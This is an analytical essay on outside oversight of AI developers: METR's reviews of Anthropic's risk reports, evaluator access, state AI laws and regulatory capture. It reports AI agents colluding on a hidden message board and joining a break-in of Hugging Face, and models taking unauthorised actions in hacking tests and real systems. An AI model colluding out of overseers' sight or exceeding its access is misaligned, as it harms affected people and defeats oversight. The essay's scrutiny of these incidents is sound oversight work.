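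If staff could vote to dismiss a chief executive, they would not have to resign or write open letters to be heard. But OpenAI's employees would almost certainly have voted to keep Altman in 2023. Many of the protests that Griffin credits to employees also came from people who had left, and who would have lost their extra votes on leaving under Ginkgo's rules. Those rules also tie votes to shares, so the employees with the most money at stake have the most power. Giving each employee one vote would avoid that, but those who owned shares would still have a reason to favour a quick release.

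## Does outside monitoring confirm what AI developers say about themselves?

Outside reviewers seldom own shares in the company they examine, and their job is to publish what they find. This should make it easier for them than for employees to contradict the company's leaders. But the company usually decides what reviewers can see, and the most active reviewer has more than once accepted a company's conclusion while finding the evidence for it weak.

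### What a reviewer can see

Anyone can judge whether a company's published arguments make sense, but reviewers may also get material that the company withholds from the public. For a February 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, a version of its sabotage risk report that included five passages it had cut from the public version (METR, 2026).

Reviewers with access to a model can also test it. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, so the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

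The most extensive form of outside monitoring gives evaluators access to a developer's staff and internal systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

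### Who pays, and who can stop publication

METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It seems to have enough other donors, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR's personal ties to the companies are closer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. The companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are good at judging its models.

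Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor after an unwelcome report.

The rules on publishing reviews have improved. Until the autumn, Anthropic could block an entire METR review. According to Akinai (2026), a Japanese press report, the new terms end that veto but still let Anthropic remove confidential information. METR may tell readers if Anthropic has removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it.

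### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models. One of the report's main claims was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing unintended goals) was low as of July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

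Anthropic gave three main kinds of reason. Its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Severe misalignment that showed up in all kinds of situations would very likely have been noticed. And if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

On 20 October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",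 and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Safety that depends on limited capabilities will not last, and it is no evidence that a developer has trained its model well. Patients may be safe from a careless trainee surgeon because he cannot yet operate alone, but that protection ends once he qualifies. Anthropic and its rivals are working to make their models more capable, so METR's main reason for agreeing gets weaker with each new model.

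The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public report carefully would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting that criticism appear, because it could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it and did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

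How much METR's agreement should reassure anyone depends on how much access METR had, because access limits how thorough a review can be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. A light review would find the problem 30% of the time, a thorough one would find it 80% of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the light review finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to about 15%. If the thorough review finds nothing, it falls to about 5%.

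METR had reached a similar verdict in May. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Much of that evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

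A steward who holds something dangerous for the public should know that it is safe, not just happen to be right. By METR's account, Anthropic has judged the level of risk correctly but has not shown that its judgment is correct.

### What closer access has produced

Anthropic announced METR's new access five days before the October review came out, so the access was not a response to that review, but it does address the review's main limitation. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low in mid-July. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

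METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help rivals go faster. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same thing. Either motive would lead to the same cuts, so the cuts are weak evidence of which one Anthropic had.

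Nothing was cut from the lightweight review in October, but much of the evidence was cut from the deeper one in November. METR now knows more about Anthropic than any outsider did a year ago, but readers must take more of its conclusions on trust. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters more that other scientists cannot examine it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and developers cannot get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

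### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI also allowed outsiders to investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out the investigation, and METR published it as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working separately had collaborated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public also learned that in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet.

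But Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe severe limits on the investigation. The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They could not use the unreleased model that had run 95% of the agents. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, Sol, to get through the material, although Sol had taken part in the activity.

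Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" when they received much fuller data near the end of the visit. If OpenAI had ended the visit a few days earlier, the investigators might have published a confident account that was wrong. OpenAI may have had good reasons for limiting the investigation, since six days of work could not have covered everything. But it chose the investigators and what they saw, and no law required it to invite them.

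Government testers depend less on a company's goodwill when they publish their findings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on 4 August. Anthropic then examined the transcripts and published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October alongside another independent report. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which made the harm possible. It no longer does this as standard practice.

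### What the law requires

Nearly all of this monitoring was voluntary. State laws are beginning to change that, but only one of the three below was in force in early December 2026. Their dates and duties come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| When | State and law | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
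| In force since January 2026 | California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers. Fines reach $1 million per violation. |
| From 1 January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. |
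| From the start of 2027 | Illinois, SB 315 | Meet duties similar to those in the other two states. |
| From 2028 | Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year, if the developer is large. |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the company recognises the incident. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident and the reporting period began on 18 July, OpenAI would have had until 2 August to report it under California's deadline and until 21 July under New York's. Neither deadline would have made OpenAI act on what its staff had seen in May.

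California's whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, worked on pretraining, and someone in his position might have to rely on older, weaker protections.

The Illinois audits are the closest these laws come to bank supervision. Their value will depend on what auditors must check. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a developer that promises very little will pass easily, as scorecards of companies' frameworks have suggested.

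Ball proposed a different way to give reviewers authority in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would license private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a selfish reason to accept oversight, even if they are not stewards. But the bodies would compete for developers' business, and a developer might choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this and relies on the government to supervise the bodies well.

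### What the companies ask for

Anthropic has asked for more oversight than the states require. In November, Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

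The bill that Anthropic had shared privately with Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no licence and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei later listed the bill among the things the company could have handled better.

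The generous reading is that Anthropic privately asked for what it thought Congress might pass and publicly asked for what it thought best, as both companies and campaigners do. This reading is hard to test because Amodei set out the stronger principles only after critics had attacked the bill. A better test will be the wording that Anthropic's lobbyists support when Congress negotiates a law, particularly on blocking models and overriding state laws.

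OpenAI has been less supportive of state rules. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, it wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, and asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a similar European code or a federal safety agreement. Its president, Greg Brockman, has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law. Brockman gave his own money, so this is not evidence of the company's official position.

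### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. A White House official told Curi that if companies find the situation so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

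In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that Karpf was answering, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led to accusations of capture. A company seeking capture would persist too, so the content of the proposals is a better reply. New York's law exempts developers with revenue under $500 million, so a start-up would not have to pay for compliance. The compulsory wait would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, and would give its rivals time to catch up, so Anthropic would be hurt most if it is in the lead.

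The accusation fits the leaked bill better, because a single federal law that replaced stricter state laws and made it very hard to block a model would be convenient for every large developer.

### Would monitoring discourage a genuine steward?

According to stewardship theory, close monitoring can frustrate loyal managers and lead them to do only what the monitors measure. Among family firms, those that combined trust with monitoring performed best, but an AI company may not work like a small family business.

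One episode at Anthropic suggests that outside scrutiny can make a company more careful. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

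Anthropic's staff apparently tried in good faith to find every incident, but they failed. METR did not find the mistake either. The staff noticed it while preparing to show the material to somebody else, much as people notice errors in their accounts when preparing them for an accountant. This kind of monitoring helps a steward correct mistakes without being accused of disloyalty. There was no sign that it made the staff less willing to do more than METR asked.

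The new state laws may have the effect the theory predicts. California's fines apply to Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin complains that the framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally, while Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right that the framework is weaker than the main policy, the threat of a fine has encouraged Anthropic to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

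Both episodes took place at one company, Anthropic, which invited METR in, so its staff may mind monitoring less than people elsewhere would. Still, the episodes suggest that the type of monitoring matters. Anthropic learned something it wanted to know when it had to show its evidence to a capable outsider, whereas a fine for breaking a promise gives any company, steward or not, a reason to promise less.
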